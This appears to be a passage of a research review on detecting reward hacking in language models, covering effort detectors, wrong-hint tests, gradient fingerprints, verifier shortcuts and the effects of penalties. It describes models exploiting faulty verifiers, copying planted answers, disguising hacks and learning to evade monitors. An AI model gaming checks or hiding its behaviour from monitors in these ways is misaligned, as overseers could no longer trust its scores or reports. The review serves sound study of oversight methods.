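| **The text does not affect the answer** | A justification of an answer the model already had | An answer from unwritten skill, from memory or from a loophole |

A skilled model can be in either cell of the bottom row, and which one depends heavily on how developers trained it. On eight of the puzzles where the reasoning had become nearly useless, Yu and colleagues first showed the model 64 worked explanations from a stronger model, without the answers. After the same reward training, causal importance reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the explanations, and sufficiency reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward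 also improved both measures without reducing accuracy. So a model that explains its quick answers badly may never have learned to explain them, and a poor explanation is weak evidence that it cheated. But these were small models on artificial puzzles, and larger models may explain themselves better without special training.

### Explaining two versions of the same question

A tester can also ask a model to explain its answers to two closely related questions and check whether the explanations are consistent. Arcuschin and colleagues did this with 4,834 pairs of factual questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. They asked 15 leading models every question ten times and looked for pairs where a model systematically gave the same answer to both.

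Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, usually said correctly that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the northern hemisphere. But when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful way. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, but they contradict each other.

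The rate of inconsistent pairs was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. In about 18% of these pairs (the median across models), the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, so the models recalling different facts when the wording changed can't explain every case. The team also found signs of the bias inside the models before they had written any reasoning.

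The tester could apply the same idea to the cube by asking the model to explain the original answer, then the answer when two opposite vertices are forbidden. A model that uses space diagonals should explain both in the same way, as 4 × 6 and then 3 × 4. If it explains 24 by counting triangles in the faces and 12 by counting diagonals, at least one of the explanations was made up to fit the answer. Pairs of explanations have been tried on models in the factual questions above, but using them to judge a flagged mathematics response is a proposal.

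Scrambled structure, the control in the chess experiments, is harder to use here, because a good model may put the shuffled words of the cube problem back in order. De Groot's missing bishop suggests a better version, in which the parts are familiar but don't fit together. For a cube with edges of length 1, the tester could ask how many triangles have sides of 1, 1 and √3. There are none, because the far ends of two edges that meet at a corner are always √2 apart. A model that answers 24 has probably reacted to the familiar wording, while a model that answers 0 and gives that reason knows how the distances fit together. This test is also a proposal, and it needs a control, since a model might answer 0 to anything that looks like a trick. As that control, the tester could ask how many triangles have all three sides equal to √2, where the answer is 8.

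## Finding exploitation that takes as much effort as honest work

Every test so far starts with a response that an effort detector has flagged. But a model could also cheat in a way that takes a lot of reasoning, and the detector would miss it. Wang and colleagues built TRACE on the premise that exploiting a loophole is easier than solving the task, and all the loopholes in their detection tests were quick to use.

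### A hint that needs calculation

A side experiment made the loophole harder to use. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on math problems whose prompts included a hint, the answer written as a calculation of up to three steps, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. The model took longer to learn to use hints with more steps, but it ended up earning nearly the maximum reward in every version.

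Wang and colleagues take the slower learning as support for their premise. The experiment also shows that a model can learn a loophole that takes some work, although three steps of arithmetic are still much less work than solving most hard problems.

They did not run TRACE on these models, so we don't know how much the extra calculation lowered the scores. They did run a 72-billion-parameter text monitor, which caught the hacks that used complicated hints but did badly on those that used a plain answer. They attribute the difference to the model having to write out the complicated hint's calculation, which gave the monitor something to read.

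An effort detector and a text monitor might therefore each catch exploitation that the other misses. But these hints came with the words "The correct answer is", which probably made it easier to spot when a model used them. A stronger model could also do the arithmetic without writing it out. If the label on the cube problem were "5 × 5 − 1." instead of "24.", such a model might still answer 24 at once.

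### Longer and harder tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models as agents with access to a command line and files, on tasks like cleaning data and searching logs. Every task had an honest solution, but the agent could also skip required work or interfere with the scoring. Exploits occurred in between 0% of runs, for two Claude models, and 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Newer models have replaced all 13, so the trends are more useful than the rates.

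When Thaman joined steps into chains of up to seven, the exploit rate was low for one or two steps, rose sharply at five and then levelled off. Thaman points out that the fifth step is the first whose result the agent can't check itself, so the jump may have more to do with uncertainty than with length.

In another comparison, Thaman made the honest work harder and left the opportunities for cheating unchanged. The median honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, for example from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be reliable on its own, but the rise across the models as a group is clear.

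Thaman concludes that models exploit a task when cheating is simpler than honest work. This supports a relative version of TRACE's premise, in which an exploit only has to take less work than the honest solution and can still take a lot. If honest work needs 23 tool calls, an exploit that needs 15 saves effort but isn't quick. To flag it, a detector would need a good estimate of how much work the task requires.

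Exploitation is also harder to detect when a task has a chain of steps. If an agent does four steps honestly and fakes the fifth, its total effort looks almost normal. Measuring effort separately for each step might help, but that is only a proposal.

### Checking the answer on an equivalent task

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports shortcuts in puzzles about toy trains. The model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must write a rule that distinguishes them, such as "trains with a red car go east". The verifier checks only whether the answer sorts the given trains correctly, so an answer can pass by referring to particular trains without stating a general rule.

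To catch this, Helff and colleagues score the same answer twice, first on the original puzzle and then on a copy in which every train and car has a new name but the colours, lengths and directions are the same. The rule about red cars works on both. An answer that depends on the old names fails on the copy, and they count it as a shortcut.

The test doesn't require access to the model's reasoning or a second response. A correct rule passes however quickly the model found it, so the test doesn't count speed alone as cheating.

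They ran GPT-5 mini on 1,000 puzzles at three reasoning settings:

| Reasoning setting | Tokens per puzzle | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 1,200 | 8% | 0 |
| Medium | about 4,900 | 23% | 32 |
| High | about 13,100 | 44% | over 80 |

More reasoning produced more honest solutions as well as more shortcuts. At the high setting, the model solved 110 of the 250 hardest puzzles with a real rule and took a shortcut on 59, so about a third of the answers that the verifier would have accepted were shortcuts. Across all the models, most shortcuts came from harder puzzles, with about 460 in the ten harder levels and about 40 in the ten easier ones. GPT-5 took 4 shortcuts, while the much weaker GPT-5 nano took 368.

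These results show that a hack can come at the end of long reasoning, but the shortcut may have taken little work. Helff and colleagues suspect the larger models fall back on shortcuts when they can't find a rule. If so, an answer forced early in the reasoning would probably be a half-finished rule that earned nothing, and TRACE wouldn't flag the response. If the model had planned to use the shortcut from the start, an early forced answer would earn the reward and TRACE would flag it. Outside researchers can't find out which happened, because OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's full reasoning.

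Helff and colleagues linked the shortcuts to the verifier by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the puzzles. The copy trained with the ordinary verifier began to score higher on the original puzzles than on the renamed ones about halfway through training, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The copy trained with a verifier that used renamed puzzles showed no gap.

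The method suits tasks where the answer is a rule, a program or something else that a tester can apply to another case. It wouldn't help with the cube problem, because 24 is correct whatever we call the vertices, so a copied 24 would pass. To test a numerical answer, the tester has to alter the problem, for example by removing one vertex from the cube.

### Guessing an answer and checking it

A model can also work hard to find the right answer without deriving it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls it solution hacking when a model gets the correct answer by searching, guessing or recalling a formula at the step the problem was meant to test.

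Eleven models wrote 3,528 solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. A panel of three language models judged each solution, and no model judged its own work. To check the panel, 21 experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution. The panel agreed with the experts about 75% of the time.

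The auditors considered some guessing legitimate. They accepted a search if it was a standard method for the problem and the check was conclusive. They also accepted citing a known theorem, working through every possible case, and using a computer-style calculation to confirm a result the model had already derived.

Two chemistry solutions show how the auditors distinguished hacks from honest work. Both models had to identify a metal salt, and both tried candidates. The first derived an equation from the data, tried iron, and used the equation to rule out other metals, which the auditors accepted. The second started from a remembered compound, thallium sulfate, and checked that its metal content matched the 81% in the question. The auditors called its solution a hack because it never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%).

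The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam. Among correct answers, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an old model included as a weak reference. Weaker models were generally flagged more often.

These figures may not be lower bounds for every model, although Ren and colleagues call them that because the panel missed 39% of the hacks that the experts found and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions. With those error rates, the panel would flag too many solutions whenever the true rate of hacking was below about 30%, because there would be far more clean solutions to flag by mistake. The 2.2% on easy problems shows that false alarms can be much rarer than 17%, so the error rates vary, and the lower figures could be too high or too low.

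### Is guess-and-check really cheating?

Mathematicians and scientists often guess an answer and then check it. If the check settles the question, the result is as sound as a derivation. In one of the study's examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root to find their approximate size, tested the numbers nearby, and found six primes with the right product. The auditors called this a hack because the problem was supposed to test number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the check proved that the answer was right. There is a good case for accepting the solution under the auditors' own rule about conclusive checks.

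The models also weren't told that the expected method was a principled derivation. The standard prompt told them to solve the problem step by step and show their reasoning, and only the judges' instructions mentioned derivation. It is hard to call it reward hacking when a model ignores a requirement that the task never stated. The results still matter for measuring derivation, but Ren and colleagues advise against using their audit on tests of recall, where remembering is the intended method.

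The researchers also tested four stricter prompts that ruled out unsupported guesses and let a model say that it could not solve a problem rigorously. With the strictest prompt, the flagged share fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%.

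Ren and colleagues conclude that most of the lost score had never reflected an ability to derive the answers. The models mostly followed the rule once they knew it, which makes their earlier guessing look less like gaming. On competition mathematics, one of the prompts raised the share of properly derived answers from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models had sometimes guessed when they could have derived the answer. A simple first step with a flagged response is to check what the prompt allowed.

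### How much can low effort find?

Nobody has run an effort detector on these solutions, but the types of shortcut suggest which ones it would catch. In mathematics, about 69% of the flagged solutions relied on a guessed formula or answer. A model that already remembers the formula or answer could respond early, so TRACE might flag it. About 25% relied on searching or on extending a pattern from small cases, where the model usually wouldn't have the answer until its search had found it.

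A model can recall even a memorized formula late in its reasoning. In a physics problem about the shape of a hanging elastic rope, the model got stuck on the analysis and only then wrote that it recalled the answer, a parabola. If it had been forced to answer before that point, it might well have been wrong.

Low effort can therefore reveal a hack if the shortcut was available to the model from the start and the honest solution takes clearly longer. It will tend to miss hacks that require searching or written work, and those the model turns to after an honest attempt fails. We can't say what percentage of reward hacks it would catch in general. TRACE's high scores don't tell us, because the researchers planted the loopholes and chose quick ones.

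The share could also shrink if developers train against the detector. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach models to hack in ways that earn the reward only after the full reasoning. They left testing this to future work.

### Gradient fingerprints

Other detectors look at how a model processes a response instead of how early it can answer. Wang, Pham and colleagues call theirs GRIFT, short for gradient fingerprint. A gradient is the direction in which training would adjust a model's weights to make a given response more likely. Their idea is that honest and hacked responses call for different adjustments, even if the text looks similar. The method has six steps:

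1. Take a prompt and the model's response, and find the five layers of the network where the internal representation changes most from one layer to the next.
2. Add a small set of adjustable weights, called an adapter, to each of those layers, and leave the rest of the model fixed.
3. Calculate the gradient for the adapters only, which is much cheaper than doing it for the whole model.
4. Compress the result to 1,024 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between responses, and scale it to a length of 1. This is the fingerprint.
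5. Sort the fingerprints into two groups with K-means, the clustering method from the search for unknown loopholes.
6. Have an expert inspect the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and decide which group is the hacking one. In the experiments, a strong language model played the expert.

Each response then gets a score based on its squared distance $d_h$ from the centre of the hacking group and $d_n$ from the centre of the honest one:

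$$S = \frac{e^{-d_h}}{e^{-d_h} + e^{-d_n}}.$$

For example, if $d_h$ is 0.2 and $d_n$ is 0.8, $S$ is about 0.65, so the response is somewhat more likely to be a hack.

The team compared the methods on partly trained models, before hacking had taken over. Mathematics and code had planted answers. The third task was AR-LSAT, multiple-choice logic questions from the American law school admission test, where the loophole was guessing. These are the approximate F1 scores:

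| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, early in training | 0.77 | 0.53 at most | 0.43 at most |
| Code | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| AR-LSAT | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The comparison slightly favours GRIFT, since an expert looks at 32 responses for GRIFT and none for TRACE. TRACE did far better in its own paper's mathematics tests, where the models had learned the loophole thoroughly, so GRIFT's advantage may lie mainly in catching hacks early. Later, once more than 90% of the mathematics responses were hacks, GRIFT's F1 fell to 0.16 because K-means tends to produce groups of similar size.

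GRIFT also worked better than TRACE for selecting responses for further training. When the team used each method to filter out suspected hacks in mathematics, 88% of the responses kept by GRIFT passed the counterfactual test, compared with 71% for TRACE. The labelling step was less reliable for code. The language model labelled nearly all the responses it inspected in the better group as honest, but only 55% to 59% of that group were honest according to counterfactual tests.

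The paper doesn't report how GRIFT treats quick, honest answers. In mathematics and code, it follows TRACE's set-up, so there were probably few such answers to test. On AR-LSAT, where GPT-5 judged the written reasoning, a response would count as a hack if the model knew the answer but explained it badly. The clusters could also reflect another difference between responses, such as how familiar the problem is.

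A better test would use a strong model on problems it can solve immediately, some with a correct label in the prompt. Researchers could then use false labels to identify which answers had depended on the label. If GRIFT still separated those answers from the rest, it would be doing something that TRACE can't.

### Deep-thinking tokens

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also measures effort, but in the layers of the network. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and researchers can read off what the model would predict after each layer. The prediction usually settles in an early layer for an easy word like "and", but for the token after an equals sign it may keep changing until close to the last layer.

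A token counts as deep-thinking if the model's prediction for it first comes close to the final prediction in roughly the last 15% of the layers. In a model with 36 layers, that means layer 31 or later. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response.

Across eight model settings and four sets of hard questions, responses with a higher ratio tended to be more accurate. The average correlation with accuracy was 0.69 for the ratio and −0.59 for the number of tokens. But each correlation comes from only five groups of responses, and the ratio's correlation varied widely. It was −0.66 for one Qwen3 model on the 2024 AIME problems.

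The experiments tested neither reward hacking nor quick, honest answers as a separate group. Wang and colleagues suggest trying the ratio as a detector. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the answer "13" settled in earlier layers after the model had already written it once. The ratio might therefore help if a number copied from a label also settles early and one the model has just calculated settles late. A tester could check where the first "24" settles in each response to the cube problem, but nobody has tried this, and a number from memory might settle early too.

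### Separating recall from calculation

If researchers could see whether a model was remembering or calculating, they could sort many quick answers directly. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested a simple version of this idea on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions. A single direction in the model's internal representation separated the two sets perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00.

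A classifier that used only the words in the questions scored 0.99, so the direction may mostly reflect vocabulary. The labels also describe the type of question, not how the model answered it, so a mathematics problem the model had memorised would count as reasoning. Nabi took the measurements at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and they can't distinguish a quick calculation from a remembered answer.

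Nabi also compared the model with a version of it after reinforcement learning. The two types of question were still easy to separate, but the direction had changed a lot (the cosine similarity was 0.45, where 1 means no change). A detector fitted before training could therefore stop working afterwards.

There may be no clean boundary between recall and reasoning. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes an edit to models' weights that removed all but 3% to 16% of memorised text. The edited models kept 95% to 106% of their performance on logical reasoning, 74% to 86% on recalling facts, and only 66% to 74% on mathematics with a lot of arithmetic. By this measure, arithmetic is closer to memory than logic is. A detector that looked for signs of recall might therefore flag a model that was just good at arithmetic.

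### When reading the output is enough

Some monitors are trained directly on examples of hacking. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained one on the activations of two models, one fine-tuned only on reward hacks and the other only on ordinary instructions, then applied it to models fine-tuned on mixtures of both kinds of data. A monitor could do well at this by recognising the effects of the fine-tuning rather than the hacking itself, so it would still need a separate test on quick, honest answers.

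An internal signal also has to outperform simple checks. In a small arithmetic experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to copy a wrong number from the prompt, which a faulty verifier accepted. A probe on the model's activations identified these hacks almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998). But comparing the answer with the number in the prompt identified every hack, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. When the probe used activations from before the model began writing, it did little better than chance.

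The experimenter then changed the reward so that an answer without written steps earned nothing, hoping to produce a disguised hack. Instead, the model went back to solving the problems honestly. The experiment used one tiny model on one task, and Wang and colleagues did get larger models to disguise their hacks.

The simple comparison worked because the number in the prompt was wrong, so no honest solution would have matched it. On the cube problem, the label and the honest answer are both 24, so the comparison can't show whether the model copied the label. An internal signal could help there, but only if it distinguishes a copied 24 from one the model worked out quickly, and none of these studies tested that.

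## Combining the tests into a verdict

No single test can tell all six sources of an early answer apart, so a reviewer has to combine several.

The table shows what each source predicts for a rewarded response with low effort. In every column except the one for a false label, the tester has removed the loophole. A dagger (†) marks a prediction that researchers have not yet tested directly on language models.

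| Source | Corrected verifier | Immediate answer | False label | Effort on harder problems | Question cut short | Altered problem | Request for missing steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised skill | Accepts | Right | Right, unless the model defers to labels | Rises | Not completed | Right and quick† | Sound steps† |
| Recalled fact | Accepts | Right if few steps remain | Right, unless the model defers to labels | Rises with the steps left† | Not completed† | Right after the remaining steps† | Sound steps† |
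| Memorised item | Accepts | Right† | Right† | Flat† | Often completed | Old answer, or much slower† | Gaps or invented steps† |
| Answer in the prompt | Accepts | Usually wrong | Follows the label | Flat | Not completed† | Right only if the model can solve it† | Sound only if the model can solve it† |
| Flaw in the verifier | Rejects | Wrong, in the form the flaw accepts | No effect† | Flat† | Not completed† | Wrong, in the same form† | Steps don't support the answer† |
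| Guess | Accepts | Right as often as chance† | May switch to the label† | Flat† | Not completed† | Right as often as chance† | Gaps† |

Rescoring alone identifies an answer that exploited the verifier. Putting a false label in the prompt identifies most answers that came from the prompt, though skilled models sometimes follow labels too. Repeated runs show whether the model guessed. The tests barely distinguish practised skill from recalled facts, but this seldom matters because developers want training to produce both.

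### Memory and narrow skill

No test reliably separates a memorised answer from a skill that is quick but narrow. Suppose a model has practised on hundreds of problems about whole cubes and none about a cube with a missing vertex. It counts by space diagonals instantly, but it can't adapt the method. When the tester forbids a vertex, it answers 24 or slows down a lot, just like a model that stored only the answer. The tester could also make the opposite mistake, because a model that had seen 24, 15 and 12 in a textbook would look skilled.

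The other columns help only a little. A model that completes the cut-off question has probably seen the problem, but it may also be able to solve it. A model can memorise a proof as easily as an answer, so sound steps don't rule out memorisation.

The distinction often matters little if the altered problems match the purpose of the task, because a model that fails them has a misleading score on the original problem either way.

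### Which test to run first

The cheapest tests should come first, because a clear result can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Read the prompt and the response.** This takes only the text. The reviewer looks for a leaked answer and checks whether the prompt allowed guessing or recall. In Thaman's tests of agents that showed their reasoning, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit rationale. The other 28% did not, so a clean text doesn't clear a response.
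2. **Rescore the answer.** This takes access to the verifier and a way to check the answer independently, but no new output from the model.
3. **Force immediate answers without the loophole.** The tester has to control where the reasoning ends, which some commercial services don't allow. Twenty answers of 10 tokens each cost only 200 tokens.
4. **Try a false label.** This works only for a known or suspected loophole in the prompt. Each run is a full response, so twenty runs of 1,000 tokens cost 20,000.
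5. **Alter the problem and ask for missing steps.** Neither test takes special access, but someone has to write the new versions, solve them and check the steps. The label has to come off first. If "24." still stands in front of the cube with a missing vertex, an answer of 24 could come from memory or from the label.
6. **Compare effort with difficulty.** The tester needs many clean problems and preferably several other models. That is expensive for one flag, but the same baseline can serve for thousands.
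7. **Examine the internals.** This takes the model's weights and usually some labelled examples. A simpler classifier may do as well. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared methods of analysing chains of thought on seven main tasks. On unfamiliar data, a classifier based on word frequencies scored significantly above chance, as did a probe on the model's activations.

### From a flag to a probability

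Suppose, using invented rates, that 5% of a model's rewarded responses exploit a loophole, and that a test for low effort flags 90% of those and 30% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 rewarded responses, the test flags 45 of the 50 exploits and 285 of the 950 honest responses. The probability that a flagged response is an exploit is therefore 45/330, or about 14%.

The reviewer now gives all 330 a wrong-hint test, which 95% of exploits and 10% of honest responses fail. About 43 exploits and 28 or 29 honest responses fail, so a response that fails both tests is an exploit about 60% of the time. In terms of odds, each test multiplies what the reviewer believed before by the ratio of its two rates:

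$$\frac{5}{95} \times \frac{90}{30} \times \frac{95}{10} = 1.5,$$

and odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 60%. A pass is more decisive here. Only about 2 of the 259 flagged responses that pass the wrong-hint test are exploits, which is less than 1%.

The answer depends heavily on how common exploits are. With the same two tests, a response that fails both is an exploit 22% of the time if the base rate is 1%, and 88% of the time if it is 20%. A reviewer can estimate the base rate by giving the wrong-hint test to a random sample of rewarded responses, flagged or not. If $f$ is the share that fails, the base rate is

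$$b = \frac{f - 0.10}{0.95 - 0.10}.$$

A failure rate of 14.25% would give the 5% assumed above. The estimate depends on how accurate the two error rates are, and small errors in the 10% rate matter a lot when exploits are rare.

The 60% figure also depends on the tests being independent, meaning that among honest responses, quick ones fail the wrong-hint test as often as slow ones. Quick ones might fail more often if the hint stays in the prompt while the tester forces early answers. A model that relies on hints will then answer early and also follow a wrong hint, so both tests partly measure the same trait. If 30% of the flagged honest responses fail, the probability drops to 33%. But quick honest responses might instead fail less often, because a model that can answer correctly without the hint is less likely to follow a wrong one. If only 5% fail, the probability rises to 75%.

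We can't tell from published results how much TRACE and the wrong-hint test overlap. Wang and colleagues used the wrong-hint test to label hacks, so their F1 scores for planted answers measure how well TRACE agrees with that test. Measuring the overlap would require another way of knowing which responses were hacks.

### Why a high F1 can hide false alarms

The low-effort detector in this example has an F1 score of 0.24. On a test set with 500 exploits and 500 honest responses, it would catch 450 exploits, miss 50 and raise 150 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.82. Only the mix of cases has changed, and F1 does not count the 665 honest responses that the detector correctly cleared in the first case. So a detector with a published F1 of 0.82 could be wrong in 86% of its flags on ordinary responses.

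Ivanova and colleagues dropped F1 partly for this reason. They multiply the share of positive cases a method catches by the share of negative cases it clears, which gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 here, regardless of the base rate. A coin flip scores 0.25. But a detector that catches 70% of exploits and clears 90% of honest responses also scores 0.63, and at a base rate of 5%, 27% of its flags would be correct, compared with 14% for the first detector. Reporting the two rates separately distinguishes these cases.

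Another option is to fix the false-alarm rate in advance. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags 2% of honest passes, then compares the share of hacks that each one catches. With 950 honest responses, 2% would be 19 false alarms. The study took its honest passes from models that had not yet had the training that taught them to hack. An effort detector calibrated this way could exceed the 2% rate later, since honest training can also make a model quicker.

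The mix can change the detector's performance as well as the metric. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tested whether language models could find hacks in records of coding work. Its dataset is also named TRACE but is unrelated to the effort score. GPT-5.2 detected 63% when it could compare several records and 45% when it saw each one alone. The ratio of honest to hacked records in a group also had a significant effect.

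### Repair, drop or penalise

How sure a reviewer needs to be depends on how the verdict will be used, because a false alarm does much more harm in some cases than in others.

Repairing the environment does the least harm if the suspicion of hacking is wrong. A model that can solve the cube problem loses nothing when a developer deletes the label, and a second look at a sound verifier wastes only time, so even a 14% chance of an exploit may justify one. Repair also removes the incentive to hack. When Helff and colleagues trained a model with renamed puzzles, its shortcuts disappeared. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing verifiers for defects before training begins. For example, a verifier for code may run only the tests that the model can see, and so reward a program that doesn't do what the task asked.

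It makes sense to drop a memorised problem, because the model learns little from it and it inflates the model's score. Wrongly dropping one problem does little harm, but dropping every low-effort response would remove 30% of the honest responses in the example, mostly on the problems the model finds easiest. The remaining problems would be harder on average, which could make hacking more likely. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems with a loophole and no monitor. Hacking took over in every run on the hardest set of problems and in 60% of runs on the easiest.

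Dropping only the offending responses does not reliably stop reward hacking. When Wong and colleagues removed every response that met their definition of a hack, hacking still took over in 4 of 10 runs. Their definition did not cover responses that tried the exploit but also solved the problem, so training kept reinforcing those. A filter that keeps every response from a model able to solve the problem could fail in the same way when a capable model copies "24."

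Penalising the response is the riskiest choice, because the model learns from every mistaken penalty. In one run by Wong and colleagues, the model never hacked, so all the detector's alarms were false. The model still learned to avoid the penalties, and afterwards the detector caught only 48% of a separate set of real hacks, down from 89%. This is only indirect evidence about effort scores, because the detector used the model's activations and the model wrote no chain of thought.

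How developers apply the penalty also affects whether detectors still work after training. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, detectors that had influenced training only through the reward still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of hacks afterwards, while detectors that had acted directly on the training loss (the quantity that training minimises) flagged none.

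Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors whose mistakes were random. At 70% and 90% accuracy, they matched or outperformed real detectors of similar or higher accuracy, probably because random mistakes leave no pattern for a model to learn. An effort detector's mistakes follow a pattern because they fall on the problems a model knows best.

Outside training, the right response depends on what the system is for. Shen and colleagues point out that early access to an answer key may be fine in an assistant for teachers but is a warning sign in a system that should derive its own answers. They suggest checking the material the system receives if a wrong key changes its answers.

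### What would penalties do to honest efficiency?

Many developers want models to reach the answer sooner because shorter reasoning is cheaper to run. *S-GRPO* (Dai, Yang and Si, 2025) trains for this with a procedure that closely resembles early answering. It cuts one chain of thought at random points and forces an answer at each. The first correct answer gets a reward of 1, the next correct one 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on, while wrong answers get 0. Across four models, responses became 35% to 61% shorter and accuracy rose by 0.7 to 6.1 percentage points. Most of the largest gain came from reinforcement learning itself, since ordinary reinforcement learning without pressure on length brought the same model to 76.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for S-GRPO. But S-GRPO used about 3,600 tokens per response instead of 9,200.

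Such a model might not get a higher TRACE score, because cutting the padding after the answer lowers the score and can cancel the increase from finding the answer sooner. If the prompt contains "24.", though, the first forced answer would already be correct, and S-GRPO would push the model to stop there. Rewarding early answers in a faulty environment could therefore teach the model the loophole faster.

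Simpler penalties on length have mixed results. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) penalized a 1-billion-parameter model for every token, and its answers to school word problems shrank from 78 tokens to 29 while accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty that varied by step, and its answers shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 4,400 while average accuracy rose from 42.3% to 46.5%. The second model probably had much more padding to remove. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) attributes the failures of simple penalties partly to ignoring how hard each problem is.

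Shorter reasoning can also make the tests in the table harder to run. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues trained three models with three kinds of pressure to shorten their reasoning (*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, 2026). In 11 of 15 settings, the reasoning became less useful for predicting the model's answers to related questions, mainly because the answers became less consistent, so a tester would need more repeated runs. A monitor reading the reasoning could usually still tell when a misleading cue had changed an answer, except when training had shortened the reasoning very heavily.

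Penalizing early answers would discourage this kind of efficiency. An honest model could sometimes lower its TRACE score harmlessly by stopping soon after it finds the answer. But if it can answer correctly before it writes anything, the main way to lower the score is to answer wrongly when the tester cuts it short, so the penalty would teach it to hide its skill from the test. The score would also become a weaker sign of hacking, as Wang and colleagues expect but have not tested.

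In the invented example, penalising every flag would punish about six honest responses for each exploit. Penalising a flag only after a failed wrong-hint test would reduce that to two honest responses for every three exploits. Even then, the model might learn to ignore all labels, as the developer hopes, or to reject only those it can tell are false.
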